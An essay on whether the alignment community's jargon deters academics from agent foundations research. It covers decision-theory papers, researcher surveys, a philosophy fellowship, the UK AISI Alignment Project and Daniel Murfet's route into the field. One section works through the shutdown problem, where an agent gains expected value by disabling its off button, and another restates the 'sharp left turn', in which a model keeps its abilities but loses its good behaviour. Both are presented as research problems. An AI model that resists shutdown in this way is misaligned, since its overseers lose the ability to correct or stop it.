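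Kocurek restated functional decision theory in standard notation within a few pages and improved it. This is fairly good evidence that the theory's language won't stop a philosopher who wants to work on it. It is also evidence that someone can understand and even improve the theory without accepting it.

Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends causal decision theory in a different way. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, calls functional decision theory an interesting alternative but thinks the causal theory gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. He starts with predictors that somebody could really build. They needn't be very good. If a predictor is right with probability R, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box when

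R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which is true whenever R is above 0.5005. Neal argues that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes.

Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person deciding can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation, whose choice determines what goes in the box. Causal decision theory then recommends taking only that box. This resembles what dxu told Schwarz, except that Neal's argument requires an actual simulation and he uses it to defend the rival theory, causal decision theory.

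Few academics, if any, have been persuaded. A critic joked in 2026 that functional decision theory (FDT) had at most one academic supporter. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) was written by a "just barely" published academic decision theorist, who offered to be counted as a supporter and thinks the theory can be repaired. Somebody else objected that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, and that a significant share of them accept some version of the theory. Nobody in the exchange had surveyed academics or these philosophers.

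### What machine learning researchers liked and knew

Two surveys looked more broadly at how AI researchers react to writing about safety, though neither tested agent foundations papers. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns reported a pilot study of 28 people, chosen at random from researchers with papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Participants rated several introductory texts on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. They preferred texts written for a machine learning audience, usually by people in the field, which tended to be more technical and less philosophical. Steinhardt's writing had the highest combined ratings.

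These texts differed in content as well as style, so the ratings can't show which mattered more. They do suggest that an author from the reader's own field has an advantage, as Kumar did with the HOL reviewer. But machine learning researchers' preference for technical writing is weak evidence of what philosophers or logicians prefer.

In a 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts least worried about AI also tended to know the fewest of these ideas.

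This figure is low for one of the field's central terms. It shows that most of these experts hadn't encountered the term, but not that it had put them off. Some may have known the idea without the name. The link with worry is also hard to interpret, because worried people have more reason to read about the subject.

### Readers who left no review

All the reviewers and critics had read far enough to form an opinion. People put off by the first page seldom write a review, so the reviews could greatly understate how often the language puts academics off. Suppose 100 academics open a paper, 60 stop reading because of the language, and the other 40 finish it and write reviews. If 36 of them object mainly to the content and four to the language, only a tenth of the reviewers would give language as their main objection, though it was the main obstacle for 64 of the 100 academics.

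The commissioned reviews partly avoid this problem because the reviewers had agreed to read the papers even if they disliked the opening. The reviews therefore give a reasonable idea of what academics think of the papers once persuaded to read them. They can't show how many would have started or finished the papers without being asked, and they omit the views of academics who declined the invitation.

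The choice of texts may also make language seem less important than it is. The three MIRI papers had abstracts, formal definitions and proofs, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper for philosophers. A forum post that depends on five earlier posts would probably have drawn more complaints about its terms. MacAskill already knew the community and posted his critique on its site, so he was unlikely to be put off by its habits.

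There is also some bias in the opposite direction, because an academic who finds a theory obviously wrong may also say nothing. Refuting it would take a week and bring little credit. A journal could learn more by asking people who decline to referee a paper why they declined and where they stopped reading.

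## What happened when the problems were put in academic terms

If the writing keeps academics away, restating the same problems in terms they already know should bring some of them in. Researchers and funders have tried this several times since 2015, with papers, a fellowship for philosophers and a large grant programme. They didn't design these efforts as experiments, and they nearly always changed something besides the wording, such as the funding available or the choice of problem.

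### Two papers on one decision theory

Soares co-wrote two papers on functional decision theory for philosophers. Schwarz refereed the one with Yudkowsky, and a journal rejected it. The one with Levinstein, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, came out in *The Journal of Philosophy* in May 2020. That journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

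Levinstein and Soares used the coined terms "functional decision theory" and "subjunctive dependence" in their abstract, but they toned down a claim. In the abstract that MIRI posted in *New paper* (2017), the two leading decision theories face "fatal counterexamples", while the journal version has only "counterexamples".

They also took their title from a puzzle that philosophers had discussed since the 1970s. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or flee to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he expects to find the man, and he is almost always right. If p is the probability that Death will be in Aleppo, a causal decision theorist compares

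Chance of surviving in Aleppo: 1 − p

Chance of surviving in Damascus: p

Once the man settles on Aleppo, he has to expect Death there, so Damascus looks safer. If he then settles on Damascus, he has to expect Death there instead, and Aleppo looks safer again. A functional decision theorist reasons that Death has predicted whatever the man's decision procedure outputs. The man's chances are therefore equally bad in both cities, so he may as well stay in Damascus and save himself the journey.

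A philosopher could follow this without having read anything on LessWrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares also used standard problems, so this can't fully explain the difference. Levinstein was a philosopher with posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois, and presumably knew what referees expect. The two papers had different referees, and luck matters at journals that reject nearly all submissions. Levinstein and Soares also had plenty of time to revise, since more than three years passed between MIRI's announcement of their paper and its publication.

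The referees may not have known whose work they were reading, either. The journal draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* has "citations redacted" where it would otherwise cite earlier versions of the theory. Authors usually redact citations to hide their identity. If that worked, MIRI's reputation couldn't have counted against the paper, but a version with both authors' names had been online since 2017.

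So philosophers will publish a paper with a coined term if it defines the term and applies it to a problem they recognise. It is less clear whether the paper brought anybody into the field. Kocurek and Neal have since written about the theory, but both side with causal decision theory. A philosopher who wanted to go further would also have struggled to find the background, because the theory's inventors had worked out much of it in conversations they never published.

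### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) stated its theory in terms of markets, which economists and probability theorists already understand. The paper was listed under logic and probability as well as AI, so that mathematicians could come across it.

A simple example shows how the market works. Suppose a share pays $1 if a certain digit of pi turns out to be a 7, and the market prices such shares at 5 cents for one distant digit after another. If the digits are as patternless as they look, one share in ten pays out. A trader who buys one of each makes an average profit of

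0.1 × $1 − $0.05 = $0.05

per share, and can go on doing so for ever. The theory requires prices that no such trader can exploit, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

Mathematicians already make guesses of this kind. For instance, the Cohen–Lenstra heuristics assign probabilities to unproved statements about certain number systems, so a number theorist could see the point of the problem without being interested in AI.

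There was at least some academic interest. The University of Cambridge's announcement of a talk, *Logical Induction*, describes the theory as "a computable approach to logical non-omniscience", which is close to philosophers' name for the problem, and mentions the implications for AI only at the end. But one talk doesn't show that any academics began contributing to the research.

If academics liked the later paper better than *Inductive Coherence*, MIRI's earlier attempt, the most obvious reason is that Garrabrant and colleagues had a much stronger theorem. Language alone wouldn't explain the preference, since Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers had already understood the problem in *Inductive Coherence* but weren't impressed by the solution.

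### Papers for a field that didn't appear

In January 2015, AI researchers and people worried about the dangers of AI met at a conference in Puerto Rico. One LessWrong user who favoured donating to MIRI later recalled that its researchers had written "a ton of formal-looking papers" for it, in case a field suddenly formed around them. As the user remembered it, nobody really read the papers or built on them.

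The same user had tried to follow MIRI's research for years. The papers seemed interesting individually but mostly very confusing, and the user couldn't see what connected them. In 2018, *Embedded Agency*, an informal, illustrated series, helped at least this reader understand the research in a way the formal papers had not.

This is one person's recollection, and that person may not be an academic. "Nobody" is also too strong, since Gillen still recommends MIRI's technical agenda papers from about that time, and a 2015 paper by MIRI researchers and a colleague described the shutdown problem, which philosophers later took up. But the account fits what the reviewers said in 2016. They complained more about missing motivation than about notation, and a paper can state a result in definitions and theorems without explaining why anyone wanted it.

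The user also thought that researchers can put off writing clearly, much as programmers put off tidying their code, but that the backlog of unexplained ideas grows. The user guessed that a group should go no more than about five years without producing something others can build on. By this standard, the Puerto Rico papers may have come too early. MIRI had then been working mainly on agent foundations for about two years, and logical induction was still more than a year away.

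MIRI also invited mathematicians to workshops during these years. A workshop is a poor test of writing, because anyone puzzled by a term or unable to see the point of a problem can ask the presenter.

### Seven months for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried paying academics to learn the field. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophers a $60,000 grant, their student fees and help with housing from January to August 2023. Fellows would hear from well-known philosophers and AI safety researchers, then work on conceptual problems. According to the comments on the announcement, one interested PhD student still wasn't sure about taking seven months away from a thesis.

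The guest speakers included Krueger, Steinhardt and Peter Railton, whose theory of ethics Muehlhauser had compared to Yudkowsky's. According to CAIS, the fellows produced eighteen papers. They also received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers. One fellow, Cameron Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark, edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety with Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS. The issue gave other philosophers a respectable place to submit such work, which partly solved the problem of career credit.

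Elliott Thornley's work on the shutdown problem is the closest to agent foundations. The problem is how to design a capable agent that neither stops people from turning it off nor tries to get itself turned off. To see why this is hard, suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. There is a 20% chance that somebody will press the off button, and disabling the button lowers the value of the outcome by 1. The agent can expect a value of 8 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it has a reason to disable it.

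Leave the button alone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Disable it: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button. If the designer then raises the value of being shut down to 12, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. In an October 2023 draft, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, Thornley proved that agents meeting a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed, even when doing so requires a sacrifice.

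An earlier draft, *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, criticises an argument common on LessWrong. People there often cited mathematical theorems as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will end up worse off than it needed to be. Thornley argued that no theorem proves this. If he is right, a designer might avoid the shutdown problem by building an agent with a different kind of preferences. Krueger thought the community was missing this sort of help from people trained to check what a theorem implies. Thornley has since published on the shutdown problem in philosophy journals.

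The fellows kept the field's vocabulary. Simon Goldstein called a draft *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, using "corrigible" as alignment researchers do, for a system that lets people correct it. J. Dmitri Gallow called another *Instrumental Convergence?*, a term most of the AI experts in Field's survey had never heard of. The fellows also posted drafts on the Alignment Forum to get comments, according to CAIS. Philosophers can evidently learn the terms and use the forum when they have seven months, a salary and people to ask.

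This is good evidence against the idea that the language keeps out anyone who wants to enter the field. It's weaker evidence of how the language affects people without such help. The fellows had chosen to apply, and some may already have cared about AI safety.

Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on another subject and some competition prizes. That is at most about $80,000 for each of the eighteen papers, which is within the range Riedel and MacKinlay's journal gave for the cost of the research behind a typical paper. So it was a reasonable price for introducing a group of philosophers to a new field.

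### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) went further in 2025. For its grant programme, the Alignment Project, it divided the subject among existing disciplines and wrote questions for each one. AISI's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own field instead of reading from beginning to end.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, for example, explains to complexity theorists that many plans for safe AI rely on people or weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. The question is when such an arrangement will settle into good behaviour. Complexity theorists have studied a similar arrangement, called an "interactive proof", since the 1980s, so they can start from theorems they know. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover who may be lying.

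UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5% of the applications. The £27 million in funding averages about £450,000 per project.

Some of the winners are eminent people from outside alignment. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study mechanism design, the branch of economics about choosing rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. They and their colleagues plan to apply it to AI systems and study what those systems should remember and forget. Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford is working on a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to the university's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. His project is fairly close in spirit to agent foundations.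 Other grants went to people and organizations already working on safety, such as LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

This is the largest response anyone has had from academics, and it came after the institute described the problems in each discipline's own terms. But the institute also changed almost everything else. It offered up to £1 million, computing power and the backing of several governments, and its researchers were available to discuss ideas throughout a project. Shortlisted applicants worked with the staff to improve their "theory of change", which is charity and policy jargon for an account of how a project will achieve its promised result. So anyone who hadn't understood why a question mattered could talk to the people who had written it.

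The choice of problems was different as well. Most of the projects the institute has described concern systems that people train today or might train soon. An economist's application to work on incentives for AI isn't evidence of interest in updateless decision theory. Chatbots were also in wide use by 2025, so an identically worded invitation would surely have drawn fewer than 800 applications in 2015.

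The institute still posted its agenda on the LessWrong forum. There, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes the topics as ones the AI safety community underrates. The institute's staff also advertised a related programme to users of Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. When a Lean user asked "Why complexity theory?", Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, replied about half an hour later with a link to the agenda.

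A second round could have shown whether the first year's applicants were still interested. UK AISI had planned to open one in the summer of 2026, but then said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. The number of the 60 teams that keep working on alignment after their grants run out will be a better sign of continued interest.

### How Murfet came to alignment

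Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, left the University of Melbourne for Timaeus in early 2025, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he explained how he became interested in alignment.

Murfet had spent decades on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations, and his interest in machine learning didn't begin with LessWrong. He became convinced that the field had deep scientific content after seeing AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, and a paper showing that AI models improve in a regular way as they get more data. He looked for a way to study this with the mathematics he knew and found a book by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. It seemed too good to be true, so he closed it and put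 it away.

In an earlier interview, Murfet said he hadn't understood the book at all the first time, when he knew little about statistics. The second time, he had a reason to read it and was ready for it. Experts can give up on academic books as well as forum posts. Murfet gave up on this one for years, even though it was partly about his own specialism.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who works on alignment, emailed Murfet to ask whether Watanabe's theory was relevant to the field. Murfet didn't answer, only because he doesn't get to every email. When Gietelink Oldenziel tried again, Murfet said no. The parts of the alignment literature he understood immediately were by Kosoy and Garrabrant, but they seemed far from statistical learning theory.

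Murfet's case counts against vocabulary as the main barrier for mathematicians. He understood agent foundations more easily than any other part of alignment, presumably because of the definitions and theorems, but he didn't take it up. He later wrote in a forum comment that he was working on mathematics "different from Agent Foundations".

Murfet changed his mind as he read more about the alignment problem and became surer that AI would keep improving. Matt Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student, talked to him about the problem more than anyone else did. Murfet also found it harder to care about pure mathematics. He had thought of his work as adding a brick to a wall that people would keep building for centuries, and that seemed less worthwhile if a machine might soon do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents of electricity.

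Informal writing did play a part. In the earlier interview, Murfet said that a 2020 online essay about scaling by the pseudonymous writer Gwern had jolted him out of his complacency. On the podcast he praised a 2022 blog post by Soares about the "sharp left turn", the idea that IanWS and Christiano considered poorly specified. Murfet thought it identified the core technical problem in alignment, and restated it in his own terms:

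1. Patterns in the training data largely determine what structures form inside a model.
2. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain far more of the data than others, and a model may learn them more deeply.
3. Developers mostly try to make models behave well by adding examples of good behaviour to the data, and these patterns may be shallower.
4. When the model meets very different data, the shallow structures may break first.
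5. The model could then keep its abilities and lose its good behaviour.

Murfet called this a fundamental problem in Bayesian statistics, and said it would be one even if nobody were worried about alignment. He also thought that people who objected to the post's comparison with human evolution were somewhat missing the point. So a mathematician can get something definite out of a metaphorical forum post. But Murfet had to translate it himself, and by then he had Watanabe's theory to translate it into and good reasons to make the effort. A colleague who read the same post without that theory or those reasons might well agree with IanWS.

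Murfet's case therefore shows that the forum doesn't stop every academic. It gives little support to the idea that forum posts recruit them, because persistent emailing and a trusted student came first. Similarly, the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild said that AI safety wouldn't have seemed a serious research area without conversations at the University of California, Irvine, with Daniel Herrmann, an older student in the same department who later refereed Demski's paper and summarised it. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who advises the Alignment Journal, is leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI because he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*. These accounts all concern people who came to AI safety, and nobody has collected accounts from mathematicians who were emailed and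 never replied.

In the forum comments, Murfet argued for recruiting academics and their students aggressively. He expected his colleagues to take up alignment if it was intrinsically interesting or likely to bring status, and he didn't mention clearer posts as a reason. He also defended agent foundations by comparing it to quantum mechanics, where physicists had to rely on abstract mathematics because their ordinary intuitions stopped working at very small scales. He expected the same to happen with very capable AI.

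In November 2025 Murfet and two colleagues ran a programme in Sydney for mathematicians interested in AI safety. Many of them want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point", according to the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, and one of the programme's main aims was to work out what questions they should ask. A glossary of jargon wouldn't give them those questions. Cole Wyeth lectured on Solomonoff induction, so the programme covered at least one subject close to agent foundations.

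### A cleaner comparison

Each of these efforts either changed something else along with the language or hardly changed the language at all. A grant programme could isolate the effect of the language quite cheaply by writing two invitations for the same grant, with the same questions, money and deadline. One would use the terms of the reader's own discipline, and the other would use the alignment community's terms, with each term defined. Each version would go to a random half of university departments. The funder would have to assign whole departments, rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to each other.

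If 2% of people who get the community's version apply, and 3% of those who get the academic version, the funder would need to send about 3,800 invitations of each kind to detect the difference reliably by the usual standards. It would need somewhat more because people in the same department tend to behave alike. That is feasible for a national funder but not for a team of five.

A smaller study could test the reading itself. Researchers would take one result, such as the proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, and vary three things:

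| What varies | One half of readers | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The community's terms, with definitions | Textbook terms |
| Motivation | The result alone | The result and a page on why anybody wanted it |
| Setting | A LessWrong page with votes and comments | A plain PDF |

This makes eight versions. Each reader would be randomly assigned one and paid a flat $100 for opening it, even if they stopped partway. About 90 readers on each side of a comparison would be enough to detect a change in wording that raised the share who finish from 30% to 50%. Each reader would count in all three comparisons, so 184 people, 23 for each version, would be enough. The fees would total $18,400, less than the smallest Alignment Project grant.

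Readers who stop early could mark the line where they stopped. Those who finish would explain the main claim in their own words and look for a mistake that the researchers had planted in the proof, to test whether they understood it. They would also say whether they thought the problem was worth working on. If textbook terms help people find the mistake but don't change their opinion of the problem, then language is an obstacle, but it isn't what keeps them from joining. If the page on motivation has more effect than the wording, then the Puerto Rico papers failed for a reason that changing the terms would not have fixed.

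The study should include logicians, philosophers and economists in equal numbers, because a term that puts off one group may be routine for another. To test whether wording matters more in one group than in another, or more on LessWrong than in a PDF, the researchers would need about four times as many readers, even if that difference were as large as the main effect.

Preparing the texts would be the hardest part. Somebody would have to change the wording without improving anything else, and a specialist would have to confirm that both versions make the same claims. A translator who also added explanations and references, as Manheim did when converting forum posts into papers, would spoil the comparison.
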